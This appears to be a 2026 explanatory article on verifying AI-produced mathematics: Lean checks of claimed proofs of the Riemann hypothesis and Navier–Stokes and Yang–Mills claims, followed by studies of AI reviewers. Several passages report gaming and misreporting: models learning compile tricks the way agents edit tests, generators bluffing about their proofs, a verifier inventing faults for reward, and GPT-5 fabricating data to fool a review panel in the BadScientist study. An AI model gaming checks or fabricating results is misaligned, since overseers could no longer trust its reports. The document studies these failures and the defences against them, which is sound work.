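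The two-line theorem needs no axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses some or all of three standard ones:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- Mathematicians may group related objects together and treat them as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
- If a collection has at least one member, a proof may pick one (the axiom of choice).

In Lean, an author can add other axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that "sorry" uses, so both are easy to find.

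### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, posted four questions to ask about any proof that an AI system has written in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives them as follows:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
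3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. For example, an author could define a proposition called "RiemannHypothesis" as 1 = 1 and then prove it. Lean files can also run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could interfere with compilation. A model that trains on successful compilations could find such a trick without anyone intending it, much as coding agents learn to edit their tests.

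Buzzard recommends a tool called Comparator for the last two questions. Lean's project timeline dates the tool's launch to June 2026. A person first writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data, and confirms that the exported theorem has the same statement as the challenge. The kernel then rechecks the exported proof. In "paranoid" mode, several independent kernels check it too.

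The question about the informal statement is the only one that needs a mathematician.

### The Riemann proof

Alpöge released his proof eight days after Buzzard's post. By HeadTopics' count, it consisted of 175,187 files containing 17,374,215 lines of Lean. He published no ordinary paper with it, so the proof could be judged only from the code.

The statement was unusually easy to trust because it was older than the proof. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. In ordinary notation, it reads:

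for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The function ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and its zeros at the negative even numbers are the "trivial" ones that the hypothesis excludes. Most textbook versions do not include the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one. The extra condition keeps this value from affecting the hypothesis. A formal statement can go wrong in small details like this, so expert review of the definition matters. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it.

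Compiling the code mostly took computing power. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof. ENTER.CO reports that a separate build at MIT, on a machine without a network connection, matched all of the proof's more than 61.5 billion bytes. The match makes a corrupted download or a hardware fault very unlikely. It doesn't rule out a bug in Lean, because a bug would produce the same wrong result every time.

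To confirm that the code proves Mathlib's statement rather than a similar one, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and another tool, con-leche, both found an exact match. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also scanned the source for hidden assumptions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the five main theorems, which cover the original hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of similar functions, depend only on the three standard axioms.

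Lean's kernel has made mistakes before, according to Xataka, so a kernel bug is a realistic worry. Rubinstein therefore ran every file through Lean's kernel again, then used nanoda, an independently written kernel, to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five results depend. Neither kernel found an error. Another checker, lean4lean, initially stopped on five files because it reached its limit on computing steps. It accepted them when Andrew Sutherland of MIT raised the limit.

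But these checkers all implement the same logical rules. If those rules allowed a contradiction, every checker might accept the same bad proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, partly address this problem. According to Mint (2026), they come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Nobody can prove that Lean's rules are consistent without assuming something beyond those rules, because of Gödel's and Löb's theorems. But a contradiction in the rules would threaten everything in Mathlib, so the possibility is hardly a reason to doubt this proof in particular.

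The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof on 21 November, a day after the release. By 1 December, critics had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a serious error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Researchers had also machine-checked some of the theorem's consequences for the distribution of primes. These checks are modest extra evidence that the statement is the right one, since a statement that was accidentally too weak would probably not imply those consequences.

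### The shorter proof and the missing explanation

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released two shorter versions of the proof, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact version is 99.6% shorter than the original and proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein checked it the next day with Comparator in paranoid mode, which took five hours, and all six kernels accepted it. He ran the check without Comparator's sandbox because his computer cluster doesn't allow it, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

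Shortening a formal proof is close to an ideal task for an automated loop. The statement doesn't change, so nobody has to check again that it matches the intended theorem, and the kernel rejects any cut that removes a necessary step. The number of lines gives an exact score. Optimizing this score can't get a false theorem accepted, but it may well make the proof harder to read.

Alpöge had written that his work with Claude came to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure as fact. He said on 23 November that the figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. So the original length was a poor guide to the difficulty of the argument.

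Its central idea has a precedent in the work of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who found a way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method counts points by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A non-zero polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most ten points.

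*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes passages from Alpöge's announcement. In them, Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of Stepanov's and says that repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers. The new proof apparently uses divisibility instead. Root.cz says a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. The size limit restricts how divisible they can be, because a non-zero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ can't be smaller than 2¹⁰⁰.

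Knowing this idea is not enough to follow the proof. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft he wrote with help from three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces this inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from these hypotheses, but has to rely on the Lean code for the hypotheses themselves.

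Alpöge similarly admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are meant to reconstruct the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed either account in full, according to Root.cz.

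On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the result to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and that it assumes exactly three extra axioms, as the company had disclosed. Each axiom is meant to be a published theorem that nobody has yet formalised. If one of them is slightly stronger than the published theorem, the extension could fail even though every kernel accepts it. Somebody still has to compare the axioms with the original papers, so the extension isn't yet as well verified as Alpöge's theorem.

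### Searching for proofs of open problems

Searching a fixed list of problems gives some idea of how often such a system fails. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus, which the Lean timeline credits with autonomously proving nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The search attempted 353 open Erdős problems, so its success rate was 2.5%. The search figures from that month also include proofs of 44 out of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), or 8.9%.

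The cost per attempt can greatly understate the cost of such a search, because most attempts fail. If every attempt cost $100, for instance, each solved Erdős problem would cost about $3,900 and each solved OEIS conjecture about $1,100. The kernel does keep the cost of checking low, since nobody has to read the hundreds of failed proofs.

A low success rate also makes mistakes in the formal statements more important. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and 1 divided by 0 equals 0. A person who overlooks one of these conventions can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Suppose this had happened to 2% of the 353 statements, or about seven. A good prover would solve all seven, and they could account for most of the nine successes. Somebody therefore has to check statements after the search as well as before it, because the search tends to find the faulty ones. Reading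 the nine solved statements carefully is a small job.

### Ten results and 218 definitions

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line because Mathlib already defines every term needed. Research results often involve objects that Mathlib lacks, so the author has to define them first. In OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results, the proofs took up 20.6 megabytes. The statements, which people still have to read, took up 55.6 kilobytes, including 218 definitions written for the release.

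Machine checking greatly reduces how much people have to read. The formal statements take up roughly 28 pages, about 1/370 of the size of the proofs, and a kernel can check the rest. But an expert must read those pages closely, because a single faulty definition can make a theorem meaningless. Suppose each definition has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. A result that uses 22 definitions, about the average for ten results if they share none, then has only an 80% chance of containing no faulty definition.

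Some faulty definitions are hard to notice because the theorems that use them still look impressive. If a definition accidentally includes two contradictory conditions, nothing satisfies it, and any claim about the objects it describes is true. "Every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime" is a valid theorem for this reason. An author can guard against this by proving that at least one object meets the definition, and that familiar examples behave as they should. A kernel can easily check these extra theorems, though a person has to think of them.

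A definition in Mathlib has usually had more of this testing, because other people have used it to prove other theorems. A new definition that appears only in the result it supports has had none. So even after a kernel accepts the proofs of these ten results, the specialists who read the definitions still have to answer the main question.

### Two Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, called *blowup*. In 2026 two groups claimed to have proved blowup, under different conditions and with different kinds of evidence. The table is based on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

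| | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 8 September | 20 November |
| Outside force on the fluid | Yes | No |
| What they released | A paper and a Lean proof | A 79-page paper |
| Last reported position | Clay called the problem "apparently" settled and began a slow review | Nobody can fully check it, because a file of numerical data for a key step is missing |

OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had produced its proof. The theorem fits Clay's official statement of the problem, which allows an outside force in a proof of blowup, but the company said it didn't intend to claim the prize. Its result left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, say they have now shown that it can, though this stronger claim currently has weaker support.

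A month after the announcement, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean code does not follow the written proof. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds if the code compiles and proves the right theorem, so it can change the argument along the way.

They show this with a small example. The task is to prove that

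x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who assumed the written proof was sound because the Lean proof compiled would have accepted a false argument.

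One discrepancy between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code concerns an estimate for the solution φ of a simple differential equation, Nφ = F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

The paper's argument treats a function on a torus as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 derivatives, its wave with frequency k shrinks like 1/|k|^(m+4). Solving the equation weakens this bound by one factor of |k|, and taking m derivatives weakens it by m more, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so its sum converges faster.

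By this reasoning the paper's estimate looks correct, and the difference is probably harmless where F has derivatives of every order. But the Lean code doesn't prove the estimate in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the code uses a different argument from the paper's to bound a pressure term, and reaches a different formula. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

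If the formal statement is right and the kernels accept the proof, the theorem is true even if the paper contains errors. But mathematicians will read the paper to learn the method, and they may build on a lemma that no machine has checked. The paper therefore still needs ordinary peer review, as Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

Bastounis and colleagues also make a broader theoretical claim, that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this claim is about a method that would work for every possible text. It provides little evidence of how often AI systems mistranslate the papers that mathematicians write, and a translator who finds an ambiguous sentence can often ask its author. The examples are more useful evidence, but they were picked to show that mismatches exist, so they don't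 show how common mismatches are.

### A dispute over "existence"

OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim has led to a more basic disagreement about a statement. Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Solving its Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a "mass gap", which roughly means that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

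The committee later released the Lean code with its own assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about what the code proves. One way to prove existence is a *compactness* argument, which approximates the theory on finer and finer grids and shows that some sequence of these approximations has a limit. By itself, this may reveal almost nothing about the limit. The official problem description explicitly rules out existence in this weak sense unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. Woit says OpenAI's result is of exactly this kind and that the company has not separately established the mass gap or anything comparable.

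Checking the proof with a kernel can't settle this dispute, because both sides could agree on every line of the code. If Woit has described the theorem correctly, he seems right that it doesn't meet the official condition, though it might still be worthwhile. He is a harsh critic of the whole announcement, so a comparison by other specialists of the formal statement with the official description would be better evidence than his summary or OpenAI's.

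### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts across many areas of mathematics, each with "OpenAI" as its only author. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports the company's claim that its models spent an average of three hours on each result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives the number of results as 706, while Quanta Magazine gives 377, most of them from a single prompt. The counts may differ because the two outlets group related manuscripts differently.

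Many of the manuscripts, but not all, came with Lean proofs. The rest need the same scrutiny as any informal argument, including those written by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for writing proofs in ordinary language. Even the formal proofs have been checked unevenly. According to Torres, Buzzard noted five weeks after the release that nobody had yet run the tests for his last two questions on many of the October results.

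Some of these 722 results may be as secure as the Riemann proof and others may be wrong, so it would be a mistake to count them all as solved problems. Checking a random sample would give an estimate of the error rate, as it would for AlphaEvolve's accepted programs. If 60 randomly chosen manuscripts contained no serious errors, we could be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 5%.

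### Is proof a social process?

The best-known objection to machine-checked proof is much older than these systems. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made it in their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which criticized program verification, the attempt to prove that software does what its specification requires. Many of their colleagues hoped verification would make software as reliable as mathematics.

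They argued that this hope rests on a misunderstanding of why people trust mathematics. After a proof is written, other mathematicians read it, look for holes, explain it to students, simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem that survives all this. A formal verification of a program is so long and tedious that nobody would want to read it or pass it on, so it would never go through this process. A computer's verification that a program is correct would therefore deserve much less trust than a good theorem.

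DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis also pointed out that what people want from a program starts out informal, while a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. This point, the problem of statement fidelity, has held up better than the rest of their argument. The disputes over 218 new definitions and the meaning of "existence" are examples of the problem.

The paper provoked angry replies. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program verification, had already attacked an earlier version as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that no vote among mathematicians can change whether a theorem follows from the axioms. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer agreed that social acceptance can't make a proof valid. But he argued that verification faces a different limit, because a proof concerns an abstract program and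 a physical computer can always fail.

Lamport's reply is right about truth, but DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were mostly asking about belief. People need a reason to think a particular proof has no errors, and in 1979 the best one available was usually the opinion of careful readers, which isn't always a very good reason. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka reports that after four years, a panel of 12 referees was "99% certain" the proof was correct. In 2003 Hales started a project to check it by machine, which he finished in 2014. More recently, readers using AI models found problems within hours in a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, which a specialist had been reading for months.

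Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, suspects problems in some well-known human proofs too, and Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* quotes him as saying that small linguistic issues have made some famous papers wrong. A proof checker's kernel is much better than a human reader at catching such errors because it doesn't get tired or fill gaps with what the author probably meant.

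Fetzer's point is weak when applied to proof checking. A computer can fail while checking a proof, but other people can repeat the check on different machines with different programs, as dozens did with the Riemann proof. A physical fault would go unnoticed only if it produced the same wrong answer every time.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, gives a more recent defence of the human process in *Human skepticism and formal verification*. He believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. Drawing on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but in his view a mathematician doesn't know the result until she has tried to doubt it herself and failed.

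Mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read, but they can normally assume that at least each theorem's author understood the proof. The Riemann proof is unusual because there is no such person to rely on. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand, according to the press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. This is a reasonable complaint about how research should work, but it gives no reason to think the theorem is false.

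On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted claims by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof about a related fluid equation, followed by Buckmaster and Alpöge's readable but incomplete Navier–Stokes paper, and then the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Digestion was separate from certainty here, since the Riemann proof was the one that the Lean community could certify the next day.

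The events after the Riemann announcement also count against the prediction that nobody would bother with a machine-checked proof. Within ten days, people had reproduced the proof, shortened it, tried to explain it and begun to generalise it. This looks a lot like the social process described in 1979, although AI systems did a large part of the work.

Program verification, the original target, has changed as well. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI model with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in such examples. Compression is also a favourable case because its most important requirement is short, namely that decompressing a compressed file must return the original. The requirements of a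 hospital's record system would be much longer, and an AI model that proved such a system correct would still depend on someone having written the right requirements.

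## Tests of AI systems as reviewers

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 722 manuscripts, and about half of them were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A proof checker can't check an argument written in ordinary language, and few people have the time and knowledge to read hundreds of manuscripts. Researchers therefore often have another AI system read them first.

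### Adversarial review

In *adversarial review*, a separate system is rewarded for finding errors in the generator's output. It lists specific objections, the generator fixes the faults or withdraws the claim, and the reviewer reads the new version. This repeats until the reviewer has no more objections or the loop reaches a limit. In some systems the reward changes the reviewer through training, while in others it is only an instruction to look for errors.

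*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses an AI reviewer for mathematical proofs. One agent writes a proof, and another returns comments until the proof passes its review. A third agent then translates the proof into Lean and fills in any gaps. Lean's kernel makes the final check, so a lenient reviewer wastes effort but can't get a false theorem accepted.

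Most research claims have no such final step, so a lot depends on whether the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. Using a different model as the reviewer may help, though companies train on much of the same text, and in Jain's small test a weaker outside model made the choice of answers worse. Hiding the generator's working from the reviewer may also help. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, gives its prover and verifier separate contexts because sharing one had led to circular reasoning.

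Tools can supply evidence that doesn't come from a language model. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes a model that wrote programs to test its own formulas numerically on a physics problem, which eliminated over 80% of about 600 candidates early on. Incentives can also affect reviews, because a reviewer that is rewarded more when the generator succeeds has a reason to approve its work.

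A second copy of the same model can catch a slip, such as a dropped minus sign, because it probably won't make the same slip in the same place. But if the model's weights encode a misconception, such as a false version of a theorem, the generator will use it and the reviewer will accept it, even in a fresh conversation. This may partly explain why models in the medical-image experiment were more likely to accept wrong answers that they had written themselves.

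*QED*'s verifier, running on GPT-5.5, nevertheless did well. It accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17 decisions. Because that sample is small, as many as 16% of the proofs it accepts could still be wrong. The figures also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reviewer specifically to find errors in proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this because a right final answer can come from bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. They trained three things in turn:

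1. **A verifier.** Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of competition problems. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the expert's score was s and the prediction s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.
2. **A second verifier, to check the criticisms.** The first verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the fault. Mathematicians therefore graded its criticisms too, and the second verifier learned to predict those grades. The first verifier's reward was then multiplied by its grade.
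3. **A generator.** It wrote a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a mark for the assessment. The mark depended on both the predicted score and the quality of the criticism.

If the verifiers judge correctly, the generator's rewards work out as follows:

| Proof | Generator's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
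| Complete | Complete, for good reasons | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, for good reasons | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The generator therefore earns a higher reward for admitting a failure than for falsely claiming success. Without this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

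Adding the second verifier raised the average quality of the first one's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the second verifier also graded this comparison, and the first had trained on its grades, so some of the gain may be overfitting to the second verifier's grading.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier criticise each proof many times, and used repeated runs of the second check to decide which criticisms were valid. A proof got a low score if enough serious criticisms held up, and a score of 1 if none did. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if both checks miss a flaw, the proof may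 get a score of 1, and the next verifier will be trained to accept proofs like it.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and criticised each one 64 times. It revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. One final model both wrote and checked the proofs. Mathematicians then graded the results, so the scores don't depend on the model's own checks. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90.

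This is good evidence that a model can usefully review its own proofs of competition problems. How much 64 checks help on an open problem depends on the kind of error. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw survives all 64 about once in a thousand times, but a flaw the model can't detect always survives.

### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia also writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which all run on the same Gemini model. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser tries to fix them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. If they run out, Aletheia can report failure.

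Separating the verifier from the generator's reasoning helped the model notice flaws it had missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards a model for guessing or bluffing, or because the long reasoning lends misleading support to a wrong conclusion. Neither explanation requires the verifier to be a different model, which would fit the idea that a fresh copy of the same model catches mistakes.

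On 30 hard olympiad-style problems, Aletheia answered 29 and scored 96% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of its answers right. Declining to answer is valuable because each wrong proof takes up an expert's time.

In December 2025 the team gave Aletheia a harder test by running it on all 700 problems then marked "open" in an online database of Erdős's questions. People graded every solution its verifier accepted, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

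| Outcome | Number | Share of clearly gradable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers the verifier passed | 212 | |
| Answers people could clearly grade | 200 | 100% |
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Right, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Right, for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Excluding 12 ambiguous cases, Aletheia failed to give a right answer to 625 problems. It gave a wrong answer to 137 of these (22%) and no answer to the rest. Its verifier's rate of false acceptance on a single proof may have been considerably lower, because Aletheia tries again after a rejection but stops once a proof is accepted. If it made five wrong attempts at each problem, and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being accepted, it would give wrong answers at about the same rate.

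The 50 correct answers to unintended questions are more worrying for a reviewer that shares the generator's weights. Where a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even when a human expert would have seen immediately that it was not the intended one, and the verifier then accepted the answer. Some of these mistakes weren't really the model's fault, because Aletheia hadn't received the database's definitions and a few of the problem statements contained errors, one of which came from a paper by Erdős.

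Of the 13 useful answers, nine were to problems already solved in the literature. The list of apparently new results shrank from nine problems to four. People spent less time checking the mathematics than searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant, and a proof checker wouldn't have helped with either of those two tasks.

The human graders didn't always agree with each other, which limits how closely an AI reviewer can match them. Five mathematicians read one of Aletheia's proofs that justified a step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted it and one considered it too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a different version of the proof.

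A later version of Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that mathematicians had proved in their own research but not yet published. It answered the same six problems in each of two runs. Most of the experts consulted accepted four answers from one run and five from the other. The headline result of six out of six counts the better answer to each problem, chosen after the experts had graded both. Someone relying on the verifier would have received 12 approved answers, nine of them right.

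The evidence that the separate verifier caused Aletheia's success is modest. Deep Think, the system Aletheia is built on, solved eight of the same 13 Erdős problems on its own with about twice as much computing power. But the team chose those 13 because Aletheia had already solved them, which biases the comparison in its favour.

### Research proposals with known verdicts

Reviewing empirical research, unlike checking a proof, requires judging whether a planned experiment could support its conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment with 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each proposal includes the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but not its results. The conference's human reviewers had given 641 of the papers high scores for soundness and 458 low ones. The benchmark excludes papers with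 middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers.

Twelve language models then classified each proposal. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the strict one told the model to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Model | Unsound proposals approved, standard prompt | Sound proposals approved, standard prompt | Unsound proposals approved, strict prompt | Sound proposals approved, strict prompt |
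|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The average model approved most of what it read. The strict prompt reduced false approvals, but it reduced correct approvals by about as much. The average model approved sound proposals 17.8 percentage points more often than unsound ones with the standard prompt, and 16.3 points more often with the strict one. The strict prompt therefore mostly made models reject more and hardly changed how well they told sound proposals from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as the difference between its approval rates for sound and unsound proposals grew from about 25 points to 39.

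If one proposal in ten is sound, then by Bayes' rule about 12% of the proposals that the average model approves under the standard prompt are sound, and 17% under the strict one. With either prompt, an autonomous research system that relied on these approvals would run most of its experiments on unsound proposals.

The conference reviewers' verdicts are an imperfect measure of the proposals because the reviewers had seen the finished papers, and a plan can look reasonable but still lead to a poor study. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. On average, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. An AI reviewer that searched the literature also approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

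Planting errors in sound work makes it clearer which items are flawed. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and altered them so that the experiment no longer fitted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions, so it caught almost every planted flaw but raised false alarms on 23 sound proposals. These flaws were severe, however, and Ho and colleagues found the model much less sensitive to subtle ones. A benchmark of obvious planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how well a reviewer would catch the errors that researchers actually make.

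Newer models than these are now available, and they may show less of this bias. However, a larger Qwen3.5 model approved more unsound proposals than a small one.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

The proposals in SoundnessBench came from honest researchers. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, studied papers whose author had done no research at all. They adapted the AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, so that GPT-5 invented the data and wrote the paper around them. It used five tactics, separately and together:

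- claiming very large improvements;
- choosing weak methods for comparison and leaving out margins of error;
- adding impressive but invented statistics;
- polishing the terminology, layout and cross-references;
- including a proof with a hidden gap.

A panel of three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. To set realistic acceptance thresholds, Jiang and colleagues first ran the panel on 200 real ICLR submissions. They set one threshold so that the panel accepted the same share of papers as the conference had, and the other at the score above which a paper had at least an even chance of being accepted by human reviewers.

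The panel accepted up to 82.0% of the invented papers. Reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Telling reviewers to look for fabrication helped only slightly, and they detected it barely better than chance.

Part of this failure was unavoidable. The reviewers read each paper once and couldn't run code or ask for the data, and well-made false data can look like real data. A human reviewer with only the paper might have been deceived too. The high scores that reviewers gave after raising a warning are harder to excuse, because they had already found a reason to doubt the paper. A research loop could reject any paper with an unresolved integrity concern, though someone would have to measure how many honest papers this blocked.

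The experiment may also understate the risk, because GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them. A generator trained on the panel's scores could learn which tactics worked best, much as training against a learned reward shifted responses towards whatever that reward scored too highly.

### Reviewers in use

Conferences have tried AI review in more limited roles. At ICLR 2025, a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews tested feedback from a language model. Ho and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such feedback can make human reviews clearer and easier to act on. Clearer reviews are useful, but they can still miss errors in a paper.

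The Decoder reports that researchers have also used Gemini Deep Think as an automated reviewer of conference submissions in theoretical computer science. In later work, the model found a serious error in a cryptography preprint that claimed an important advance. The paper's theoretical definition did not quite match its technical construction, and human reviewers had missed the difference. Independent experts confirmed the error, and the authors revised the preprint.

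Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted it on 20 November 2026, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

No human could have read the whole draft carefully in eight hours, so the case shows that AI models can speed up the search for errors in a very long argument. It doesn't give a success rate, because people whose models found nothing, or found errors that weren't real, had little reason to write to Vakil. A reported problem may also be a gap that the author can fill.

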